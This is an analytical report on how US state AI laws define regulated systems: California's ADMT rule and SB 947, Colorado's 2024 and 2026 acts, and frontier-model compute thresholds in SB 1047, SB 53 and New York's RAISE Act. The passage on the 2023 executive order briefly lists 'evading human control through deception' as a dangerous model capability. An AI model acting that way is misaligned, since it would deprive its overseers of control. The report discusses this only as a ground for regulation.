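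Industry groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the cost of the earlier drafts and to their coverage of ordinary software that only informs a person's judgment. They also argued that the agency was making AI policy that should be left to the Legislature. Newsom sent the agency a letter in April 2025 warning of unintended consequences, and the narrower definition appeared the next month. Labor and privacy advocates replied that companies could now avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on the software's output, and that the people affected would never find out.

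The three conditions address part of the advocates' objection, because a reviewer's signature alone does not meet them. The stronger part of the objection is that a business judges for itself whether its reviewers really analyze anything. If it decides that they do, it does not have to give the ADMT notice that might prompt someone to question that judgment. New York City's hiring law has the same weakness. California's agency can at least demand evidence, such as how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they departed from the software's recommendation.

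The agency's board adopted the rule in July 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply, so there is no evidence yet of how the test works in practice.

### Employment rules and SB 947

California's civil rights regulators took the broadest approach. Their employment rules, in force since October 2025, cover a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about a job or its benefits. The quoted wording repeats that of the 2019 Algorithmic Accountability Act. This broad definition burdens employers less than it would elsewhere, because the rules mainly apply an existing ban on discrimination and require employers to keep records for four years.

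The Legislature passed SB 7 in 2025 to give workers more protection, but Newsom vetoed it. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a successor, SB 947, in February 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026). Newsom signed it on September 30, and it will apply from July 1, 2027. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 947*) uses the inventory law's definition of an ADS almost word for word.

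SB 947 forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. No other state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must notify the worker and have a person corroborate the output with the data behind it or with other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The Chamber of Commerce complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The complaint about undefined standards is fair, because the law defines neither "solely" nor "primarily".

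McNerney's bill compensates for this vagueness by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows in a case that an employer used an ADS to discipline a worker, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the law's requirements. That makes it risky for an employer to describe its process as less automated than it is. But a dismissed worker must first learn that software was involved, and an employer that privately decides it did not primarily rely on the system will not send a notice.

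SB 947 excuses employers from giving similar notices under other state laws but leaves the ADMT rule in force. A large private employer may therefore have to apply all three California standards to one decision, and the standards are easy to confuse. SB 947 covers systems that "assist or replace" human discretion, but CDF Labor Law (2026) told employers that it covers techniques that "make decisions or facilitate human decision-making", which is the test in the civil rights rules.

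Suppose a warehouse company uses a trained model to score its workers' productivity and dismisses some of those with low scores after July 2027.

| How the company decides | Civil rights rules | SB 947 | ADMT rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software dismisses the worker and nobody reviews it | Apply | Forbidden | Applies |
| A supervisor looks only at the score and signs | Apply | Probably forbidden | Applies |
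| A trained supervisor relies mostly on the score, checks it against the worker's file and can overrule it | Apply | Allowed, with a notice | Does not apply |
| A trained supervisor weighs the whole file and gives the score little weight | Apply | Allowed, with no notice | Does not apply |

The standards differ most in the third row. The worker loses the job mainly because of a score, and SB 947 requires the company to disclose that. The ADMT rule alone would not require disclosure, because the supervisor's review counts as human involvement. SB 947 has no equivalent for a tenant or borrower in the same position. AB 1018 would have required a notice, but it did not pass. Colorado's 2026 law uses the phrase "materially influence", which could cover a score that a person reviews before deciding.

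## Colorado and Connecticut, 2023 to 2026

Colorado was the first state to enact a broad law on private companies' use of AI in consequential decisions, and it replaced that law two years later. Many of the ideas in the first version came from outside the state. In summer 2023, legislators from nearly thirty states joined a bipartisan group on AI led by Connecticut state senator James Maroney, according to Byte Back, a privacy law blog. Maroney's bill, Connecticut's SB 2 of 2024, combined proposals from earlier state bills. It passed the state Senate but stalled after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, according to IAPP. Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of Colorado's Senate, sponsored a similar bill, SB 24-205, which the legislature passed on May 8, 2024.

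### From "key factor" to "substantial factor"

As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated general-purpose models separately from "high-risk" AI systems. It defined a general-purpose model as any AI system that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of other products. The wording closely follows the European Union's AI Act. A developer of such a model would have had to have a copyright policy, summarize the model's training content, and explain its abilities and limits to companies that built on it. These duties would have applied whether or not anyone used the model to make a decision about a person. Connecticut's SB 2 also defined general-purpose models separately.

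The draft's other main category, high-risk systems, included a system only if someone had "specifically developed and marketed" it, or deliberately modified it, to make a consequential decision or be a "substantial factor" in one. California's AB 331 had used nearly the same test. An ordinary chatbot would not have counted as high-risk, but its developer would still have had the duties for general-purpose models.

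The version that the Colorado General Assembly passed does not define a general-purpose model. It also drops the purpose test and defines a high-risk system as any AI system that, in actual use, makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one. A chatbot could therefore qualify because of how a bank or landlord used it, regardless of what its developer intended.

The meaning of "substantial factor" changed too.

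| Version | Wording | A score that a loan officer reads with other papers |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced | "a key factor in a human's decision-making" | Counts only if it is a key factor |
| An amendment | A factor that "assists in making, and is capable of altering the outcome of", the decision | Counts if it could have changed the result |
| As signed | The same two conditions, plus a sentence on content "used as a basis" for the decision | Counts if it could have changed the result, and perhaps in a few other cases |

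The Colorado General Assembly amendment replaced "key factor" with a much lower threshold. A substantial factor no longer needed any particular weight, since even a minor score can tip a close case.

The added sentence in the signed act resembles the wording of Senator Wyden's 2022 bill, under which a result "serves as a basis" for a decision. The added sentence could matter when a company has two reasons for a decision and either would be enough. For example, a lender might reject an applicant who has both a low software score and no income. The signed act arguably covers the score because it was one basis for the rejection, even though changing it would not have changed the outcome.

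### A list of exclusions with no effect

The 2024 act lists 18 technologies that are not high-risk systems:

- **Security and fraud:** anti-malware, anti-virus, cybersecurity, firewalls, and anti-fraud technology without facial recognition
- **Internet services:** networking, domain registration, website loading, web caching and web hosting
- **Office and other software:** calculators, databases, data storage, spreadsheets, spell-checking, spam and robocall filtering, and video games that use AI
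- **Conversation:** certain systems that communicate with consumers in natural language

The last item covers chatbots that give people information, make referrals or recommendations, and answer questions. To qualify, a chatbot must also have an "accepted use policy" against generating "content that is discriminatory or harmful".

All 18 exclusions lapsed if the technology, once in use, made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The same test made a system high-risk, so the list could not exempt anything that the main definition covered. For example, a chatbot that only suggested recipes was never high-risk, even without a use policy, and a chatbot with an excellent policy became high-risk as soon as a bank used it to assess borrowers. The list may still have reassured companies that sell spreadsheets or run websites.

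Two other exclusions did have an effect, because they lack that condition. One exempts AI intended to perform "a narrow procedural task". The other exempts AI that looks for patterns in past decisions, as long as it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review.

### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, Workforce Bulletin reported. The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026.

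Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to stop the act in April 2026. On April 27 a federal court issued a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement while the case continued, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

By then, according to a Mondaq summary, a Colorado policy work group had proposed a replacement built around automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman sponsored SB 26-189, and Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. The definitions in the bill as first published match those in the signed act, so the negotiators had probably settled the wording before the bill was introduced.

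SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The repeal of the 2024 act takes effect the same day, so the 2026 act, read literally, left the 2024 act in place for the six months after June 30. That seems to have had little practical effect, because enforcement was still suspended in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). "Substantial factor" thus became a model for other states' bills without any published ruling or enforcement action showing how it worked.

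### The two acts, phrase by phrase

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines ADMT broadly, then defines "covered ADMT" as ADMT that a company uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. It separately defines "materially influence."

| Part | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) | Effect on reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | A "machine-based system" that "infers" from inputs how to generate outputs | Technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" | Wider for simple software |
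| Outputs | "content, decisions, predictions, or recommendations" | "predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings, scores, or other information" | Little change |
| Role | "assists in making" the decision and "is capable of altering the outcome" | Is "a non-de minimis factor" and "affects the outcome" | Narrower |
| Prices | Any material effect on "cost or terms" | Only differences likely to limit, delay, deny or "fundamentally alter" access | Narrower |
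| Areas | Eight | Seven, without legal services | Narrower |

The first row is an exception to the general trend. A formula that an official invents does not obviously "infer" anything, so the 2024 act might not have covered one like Idaho's, which cut Medicaid benefits in Excel. But the formula does use computation, and the 2026 act excludes spreadsheets only if they "require human analysis" and contain neither machine learning nor a foundation or large language model. A spreadsheet that cuts benefits automatically doesn't require human analysis, so it remains ADMT.

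The personal-data requirement probably excludes very little, because software can hardly score an applicant without processing information about them. The 2022 federal privacy bill had a similar requirement but left out data on employees and job applicants. Colorado avoided that gap by expressly including both groups in its definition of "consumer".

The change in the software's role matters more. A caseworker might read a risk score, disagree with it and approve the benefit anyway. The 2024 act covered that score because it was capable of altering the outcome, but the 2026 act probably doesn't, since the score did not affect the outcome in any ordinary sense. However, the 2026 act also gives "ranking" and "scoring" as examples of how an output can affect an outcome. A program that cuts 300 rental applications to a shortlist of 20 would clearly count, even if a person chose the tenant from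 the shortlist. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" do not count.

The 2026 act covers fewer pricing decisions than the older act. It covers a lender that approves every applicant only if the interest rate its software sets is reasonably likely to restrict or fundamentally alter someone's access to credit. The last text of California's AB 1018 had very similar wording, and a borrower who paid slightly more would probably have no right to an explanation under either text.

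The act covers less than its list of seven areas suggests. An insurer subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms counts as compliant in its insurance business. Colorado health-care providers subject to federal medical privacy rules are exempt from most of the act, except when they make employment decisions. They must still give patients a general notice and make some disclosures about financial assistance.

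The definitions are also slightly circular. Routine decisions are not consequential if they do not "materially influence" a person's eligibility or access, but the act defines "materially influence" as something ADMT does to a consequential decision. A judge could give the phrase its ordinary meaning in the exclusion for routine decisions, so the flaw is unlikely to do much harm.

### People in the process

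Colorado's act is broader than California's ADMT rule in some ways. It has no minimum company size and covers nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. It also covers technology used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision, as long as the output materially influences the result.

Human review also has different legal effects in the two states. California's rule does not cover a decision that a qualified person has properly reviewed. In Colorado, review mainly comes after the decision, when someone who receives an adverse outcome can ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the output, and must "not default to the system output".

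For example, loan officers in California and Colorado might each study an applicant's file, consider a model's low score and reject the loan. If the California officer meets the rule's three conditions, the lender has no ADMT duties for that decision. In Colorado, if the score affected the result, the lender must post a notice that it uses covered ADMT and, within 30 days of the rejection, describe the role the technology played. A notice that meets federal credit laws can satisfy these requirements if it contains the same information.

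### Chatbots and unintended uses

The 2026 act mentions "foundation models" and "large language models" only in its spreadsheet exclusions, and it defines neither. The act covers a general-purpose model, as it does other software, when someone uses the model's output to materially influence a consequential decision. The definition of ADMT includes "other information", so it can cover written assessments as well as scores.

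The act also rewrites the natural-language exemption. A system that converses with consumers is not ADMT if it meets two conditions:

1. It is not "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision.
2. It has an acceptable use policy that prohibits using its generated content in such a decision.

Unlike the 2024 exemption, this one can have a practical effect, because it can still apply when someone uses the system for a consequential decision. Its scope depends on whose intention the first condition refers to. "A person" could mean anyone, including a landlord who decides to screen tenants with a chatbot. A chatbot company would prefer it to mean the company that supplies the system.

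The broader reading fits the text better, because the drafters wrote "by the developer" where they meant only the developer's plans, as in the section on liability. The choice of reading would also determine whether the act covers a hiring manager who asks an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants.

The second condition gives chatbot companies a reason to ban consequential decisions in their terms of use. A policy that permitted such decisions with human review would apparently not meet the condition. The act doesn't require companies to enforce the ban, so a company could in principle qualify even if its customers often ignore it.

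A second exclusion covers a tool that an individual uses only to present, organize, summarize, translate, draft or route information for "human review of administrative processing". The last phrase is hard to interpret. It may limit the exclusion to office paperwork. If the exclusion is broader, it could exempt a chatbot that summarizes a 40-page rental application and emphasizes one late payment. Elsewhere the act excludes summaries from consequential decisions only if the system produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. That test is better because it accounts for summaries that could steer the reader.

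### What developers owe

Even when a chatbot counts as covered ADMT, its developer may have no duties. Under the act, a developer must give deployers documentation only for uses for which the system was "marketed, advertised, configured, contracted, sold, or licensed". Learning of another use does not create a duty, because a developer's awareness matters only if the use is "consistent with the intended and contracted uses". A component maker is not a developer if it did not actually know that someone had built its component into a covered product.

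The 2024 act was somewhat stricter. It limited a developer's duty of care to risks from "intended and contracted uses", but also required a statement of the system's "reasonably foreseeable uses". The 2026 act requires a statement only of intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate ones. For example, a chatbot company can easily foresee that some landlords will use its product to screen tenants, even if it never intended that use.

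The deployer carries most of the responsibility for these uses. Under the broader reading of the exemption, a landlord who screened tenants with an ordinary chatbot would have to give them notices and, after a rejection, a chance at human review. But the landlord would have no right to the developer's documentation and would only have to pass on technical details the developer had supplied, so a rejected tenant might learn little more than that a chatbot was involved.

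Liability for discrimination is divided the same way. A developer can be liable under existing civil rights law only for uses it intended, documented, marketed or otherwise arranged. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that the act voids contract terms that protect a company from liability for its own discrimination. This rule does not apply to a developer that met its documentation duties if someone used its product in an unintended way. A chatbot company could therefore require a business customer to cover its losses from such a use.

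The allocation is sensible for a developer that knows nothing about the customer. It is less convincing for one that knows thousands of customers use its model to screen tenants but avoids advertising it for that purpose. Byte Back (2026) reports that Colorado's draft rules would extend duties to "midstream developers", which could help when another company adapts a general model before a landlord uses it, but would not help when the landlord uses the chatbot directly.

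### The case for narrowing

Industry groups began asking for a narrower law soon after Polis signed the first one. A December 2024 proposal from the software trade group BSA (2024) would have tied "high-risk" to a system's intended purpose, much as the first draft of SB 24-205 had done. The legislature adopted a similar limit for developers but not for deployers.

Many in the technology industry also feared that the 2024 act would cause companies "to avoid doing business in Colorado", according to the law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The replacement's sponsors accepted part of this argument. Coleman said in an announcement from the Colorado Senate Democrats that the bill protected consumers and was "reasonable for businesses to comply with".

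But the cost of the 2024 act came mostly from its duties. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new act drops the duty of reasonable care and the required impact assessments, risk-management programs and detailed consumer disclosures. Without them, a broad definition would mostly have required companies to send more notices and review more decisions. Cost is therefore a better argument for the lighter duties than for the narrower definition.

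A stronger reason to change the wording is that a company can't easily tell whether an output was "capable of altering" a decision, because almost anything a decision-maker reads might alter it. The replacement wording, "affects the outcome," is more precise about the amount of influence but harder to prove, because it requires evidence of what actually happened.

### The presumption in the draft rules

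The act allows, but does not require, Colorado's attorney general to adopt rules clarifying "materially influence" with "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators". The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027. The office published draft rules in August 2026 and a revised draft on October 6, and held a hearing on October 26.

According to a letter for the hearing by Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*), the October draft would presume that an output influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". A company could rebut the presumption with evidence of, for example, an independent review of substantial information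 or a hard cutoff that the company consistently applied.

If a reviewer agreed with the software on 90 of 100 applications, the presumption would apply to those 90. Crenshaw objects that this "conflates correlation with causation" and "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". His objection is reasonable, because a good model and a good reviewer will often reach the same result independently. He proposes a test of whether the reviewer understood the subject, considered other relevant information and had the power to reject the result.

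However, the company holds the evidence about how its reviewers work, and a rejected applicant has almost none. Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to show what a reviewer was thinking. California's SB 947 places a similar burden of proof on employers for the same reason. A company whose reviewers do examine each file should be able to rebut the presumption if it keeps records.

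Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria, such as "if-then" cutoffs, because these "exercise no discretion of their own". This argument is weaker because the act's test is whether an output affects the outcome, and a program that rejects everyone below a set score determines the outcome every time.

Consumer advocates, including EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay, have instead urged the state to adopt stronger rules, and EPIC's Kara Williams testified at the October hearing. Perhaps the best argument for stronger rules is in the sponsors' announcement, which says that people who lose a job, a home or health care because of automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". Under a narrow reading of "materially influence", many of those people would never receive a notice.

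### Connecticut after 2024

Maroney brought SB 2 back in 2025. The Connecticut Senate passed it again, but Lamont still opposed its main requirements and the House did not vote on it. In 2026, the state enacted an AI law known as the CART Act, and some of its duties began on October 1.

One of those duties differs greatly from the rules on high-risk systems that Connecticut's 2024 bill shared with Colorado's. Mills reports that when employers file the advance notice that federal law requires before a mass layoff, they must disclose whether the layoffs involved AI. A company that replaced 200 call-center workers with a chatbot would have to disclose this, even though the chatbot never assessed those workers. A definition limited to software that influences decisions about individuals could easily exclude that chatbot.

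## "Frontier model" definitions based on training compute, 2023 to 2026

Colorado's 2026 act covers a general-purpose model only when someone uses it in a decision about a person, so it does not address dangers such as automated attacks on computer systems. To give officials early warning of those dangers, drafters began in 2023 to define some models by how developers trained them, chiefly by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). California and New York have since enacted such definitions. Illinois has its own frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

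### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". The first part of its definition, which Cavello and colleagues reprint, required a model to be trained on "broad data", work in many contexts, and contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", which are the numbers adjusted during training.

The model also had to be good at tasks that pose "a serious risk to security", the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it became good at them. The order gave three examples:

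- making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically
- evading human control through deception

A developer could not escape the definition by adding safeguards, because the order counted what the model could do without them.

Nobody can apply a test like that before training, because a model's abilities become clear only afterward. The order therefore paired the definition with a compute threshold. The Department of Commerce's proposed reporting rules covered training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

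Ranjit Singh, who wrote the handbook's entry on the order, compares this use of compute to nuclear controls, in which officials track fissile material as a sign of where danger may arise. He sees the order as a shift from regulating what AI does to governing what it can do.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. State legislators kept the 10^26 threshold but mostly left out the list of dangerous capabilities, which returned in federal bills in 2025 and 2026.

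### Working out a model's training compute

Engineers estimate the compute for an initial training run with a rule of thumb:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

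Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is less than half the threshold. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

A model's advertised size can overstate its training compute, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token and the formula counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, training it on the same 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold.

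The formula also leaves out training after the initial run, when developers usually fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs. State bills have treated this later training in different ways.

### SB 1047: compute and cost

California's SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, passed the Legislature in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. It applied to "covered models", which it defined as those trained using more than 10^26 operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

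The cost test would have become harder to meet as computing got cheaper. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the next generation of chips is twice as fast at the same price, the same run costs about $69 million, and the bill would no longer cover an identical model. The test would therefore have exempted models for a reason unrelated to their danger, though supporters could defend this as protection for smaller companies.

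Under SB 1047, if a company fine-tuned someone else's covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, the result became a separate covered model and the company became its developer. Otherwise, the bill treated the result as a derivative of the original.

According to the California Legislature's digest, the bill would also have required a state agency to issue regulations every year from 2027 to revise the definition, with a board's approval.

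In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report warned that tests based on the developer's characteristics might miss key players and suggested that training compute thresholds may be the "most attractive option", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

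### SB 53: counting later training

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. The California Department of Technology reproduces the law's main definitions in *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a web page on the law's annual review. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". That total includes the computing power the developer uses for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

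Counting the computation used after the initial training run can determine whether SB 53 applies to a model. If a company spends 6 × 10^25 operations on the initial run and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the law's threshold of 10^26. Miranda Bogen, who wrote the handbook's entry on SB 53, notes that earlier definitions typically counted only the initial training, although research increasingly shows that later training affects what a model can do.

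A drawback of counting later training is that a model can become a frontier model after its release. In the example, the company might release the model after the initial run and add the reinforcement learning over the next six months. It would need to keep a running total of training compute, and it might not know on the release date whether the duties would eventually apply to it.

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's fine-tuning rule. A startup that slightly modifies another company's frontier model arguably has a frontier model, because the model's compute total includes its original training. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so the startup is not a frontier developer, even if it removes the model's safeguards.

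SB 53 also requires a frontier model to be a foundation model, meaning one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Bogen considers these phrases "under-defined". A model that designs only proteins would probably not qualify, however much compute was used to train it. The 2023 order set a lower compute threshold for such models, but SB 53 does not.

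A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a model. The heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue test of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and later amendments raised it to $500 million. Senator Scott Wiener's office had announced the bill as a requirement for "the largest AI companies" in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

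SB 53's revenue test is an odd way to identify the developers that matter most. A laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train one of the world's largest models, yet have only the lighter duties because it sells nothing for years. The test makes more sense as a measure of who can afford to comply, although a laboratory that can pay for such a training run can surely afford to write a safety framework.

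### New York's RAISE Act and its distillation clause

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating changes. She signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

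The version signed in December resembled SB 1047. It covered any AI model that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train. It also covered smaller models produced by "knowledge distillation", as A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains, if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, often using the larger model's answers as training material.

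The amendment removed the cost test and the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also limited the definition to foundation models. It replaced a test based on a developer's spending on computing with California's $500 million revenue test.

| Part of the definition | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) | RAISE as first signed (2025) | RAISE as amended (2026) |
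|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Training cost | Over $100 million | No test | Over $100 million | No test |
| Developer's size | No separate test | Over $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Over $100 million spent on frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties |
| Fine-tuning | Separate threshold | Added to the total | No separate rule | Follows California's approach |
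| Distilled models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Covered above $5 million | Not mentioned |

The distillation clause mainly covered small models made by companies that had already built large ones, so dropping it had a limited effect on other developers. Under the December text, a startup that spent $8 million distilling another company's model would have had a frontier model, but it would not have been a "large developer" because it had not spent $100 million in total.

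Four hypothetical developers show how the texts differ:

- **A** has $10 billion in revenue. It spends 6 × 10^25 operations on an initial run and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for $150 million in all.
- **B** has wealthy investors but no revenue. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $200 million.
- **C** has $50 million in revenue. It fine-tunes a model like B's with 4 × 10^25 operations for $20 million.
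- **D** has $10 billion in revenue and a $200 million frontier model, which it distills into a small model for $8 million.

| Developer and model | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as first signed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | Unclear | Full duties | Unclear | Probably full duties |
| B's model | Covered | Lighter duties | Covered | Lighter duties at most |
| C's fine-tuned model | Covered | No duties | No duties | Probably no duties |
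| D's small model | Probably not covered | Not a frontier model | Covered | Not a frontier model |

The entries for A are unclear because neither SB 1047 nor the first RAISE text specified whether reinforcement learning counted toward the 10^26 threshold. New York's amendment probably covers A, but it no longer covers D's small model and it exempts B from the heavier duties. California's and New York's definitions now largely match, so a developer can do one calculation for both.

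### What the count leaves out

Training compute excludes the computation a model uses when it runs. This omission matters more now that developers have built models that reason at length before answering. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if a user lets a model generate a million tokens on a problem instead of a thousand, the computation for that answer rises about a thousandfold. The answer may be much better, but the model's training compute stays the same.

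Companies also have far more capacity to run models this way. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An attacker could run thousands of copies of a model just under the training-compute threshold, and the computation used to run them would not make it a frontier model.

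SB 53 may count some of this computing indirectly. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the best of them, and a regulator could reasonably count the computing for those attempts as part of training. The law doesn't mention computing that a developer uses to generate training material with a different model.

That gap is widest for distillation. Training a small model with 30 billion parameters on five trillion tokens of a larger model's answers takes about 9 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the threshold. The small model's abilities, however, depend on the far greater computing used to train the larger one. A regulator might argue that distillation is a "material modification" of the larger model, but that argument would probably fail because the small model is a new model with its own parameters.

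The definitions also apply to each model separately. Suppose a company combines five specialized models, each trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and adds software that sends each task to the best model for it. The company has used 1.5 × 10^26 operations in total but has no frontier model. Bogen adds that SB 53 may not cover the other parts of a product such as ChatGPT, including its safety filters and the software that lets a model use tools. Changing only those parts can make a model much more capable or much safer.

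### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

The best-known criticism predates both state laws. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models had repeatedly outperformed much larger ones because developers had improved their data and training methods. A fixed threshold would therefore miss some risky models and cover some harmless ones.

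Later developments have supported much of her argument. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's website, notes that leading laboratories have trained sophisticated models with less compute than earlier models needed. (FLOPs, or floating-point operations, are the usual unit of training compute.) The article warns that further efficiency gains could make thresholds less relevant to regulators' goals.

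Defenders of the thresholds accept that compute is an imperfect measure. LawAI, a legal think tank that commented on the California report, argues that a threshold should be "clear, measurable, and verifiable" and correlate with the risk in question, and that compute currently meets those criteria best. The correlation has some basis because, as Bogen explains, early research found that models became more capable when trained with more compute, and nobody could reliably predict when a dangerous ability would appear.

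The strongest argument for defining frontier models by training compute is that a developer can estimate roughly how many operations a large training run will take before it starts, because it has to budget for chips and electricity. SB 53 can therefore include anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. A definition based on dangerous capabilities could not apply until someone had built and tested the model, and a developer that wanted to avoid coverage would have a reason to test it badly.

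The claim that compute is verifiable is weaker, because developers can measure it but outsiders often can't. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, but labels the figure "speculative" and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the threshold. Epoch could calculate a more precise figure of 2.5 × 10^25 for Doubao-pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, from the number of parameters and the size of the data set. Companies that publish less are harder to check, so a regulator would need the power to demand their records.

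How much these errors matter depends on what the law requires of models above the threshold. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose how they manage risk, so if the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer has to write some unnecessary documents. A law that banned or licensed models based on compute alone would need a much closer link between compute and danger than anyone has shown. Missing a dangerous model is harder to excuse, because the state would learn nothing about it until something went wrong. The Legislature accepted that risk openly. In its findings, *California SB 53* (2025) concedes that models from smaller companies, or from "behind the frontier", may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and require another law.

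### More models above the line, more capability below it

When Biden signed his order in 2023, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. The first in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch projected from current trends that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures include only models that Epoch considers notable, so the total could be higher.

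*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts, with 90 percent confidence, that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. It finds that the number of models above any fixed threshold grows faster each year. If the threshold were instead set at a tenth of the training compute of the largest existing model, about 15 models a year would meet it, and that number would stay roughly stable, although the uncertainty is wide.

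The growth in the number of models may be less of a burden than it sounds, because the heavier duties in California and New York fall on developers, and one developer can release many models. Even 200 models could come from a few dozen companies, only some of which would have $500 million in revenue.

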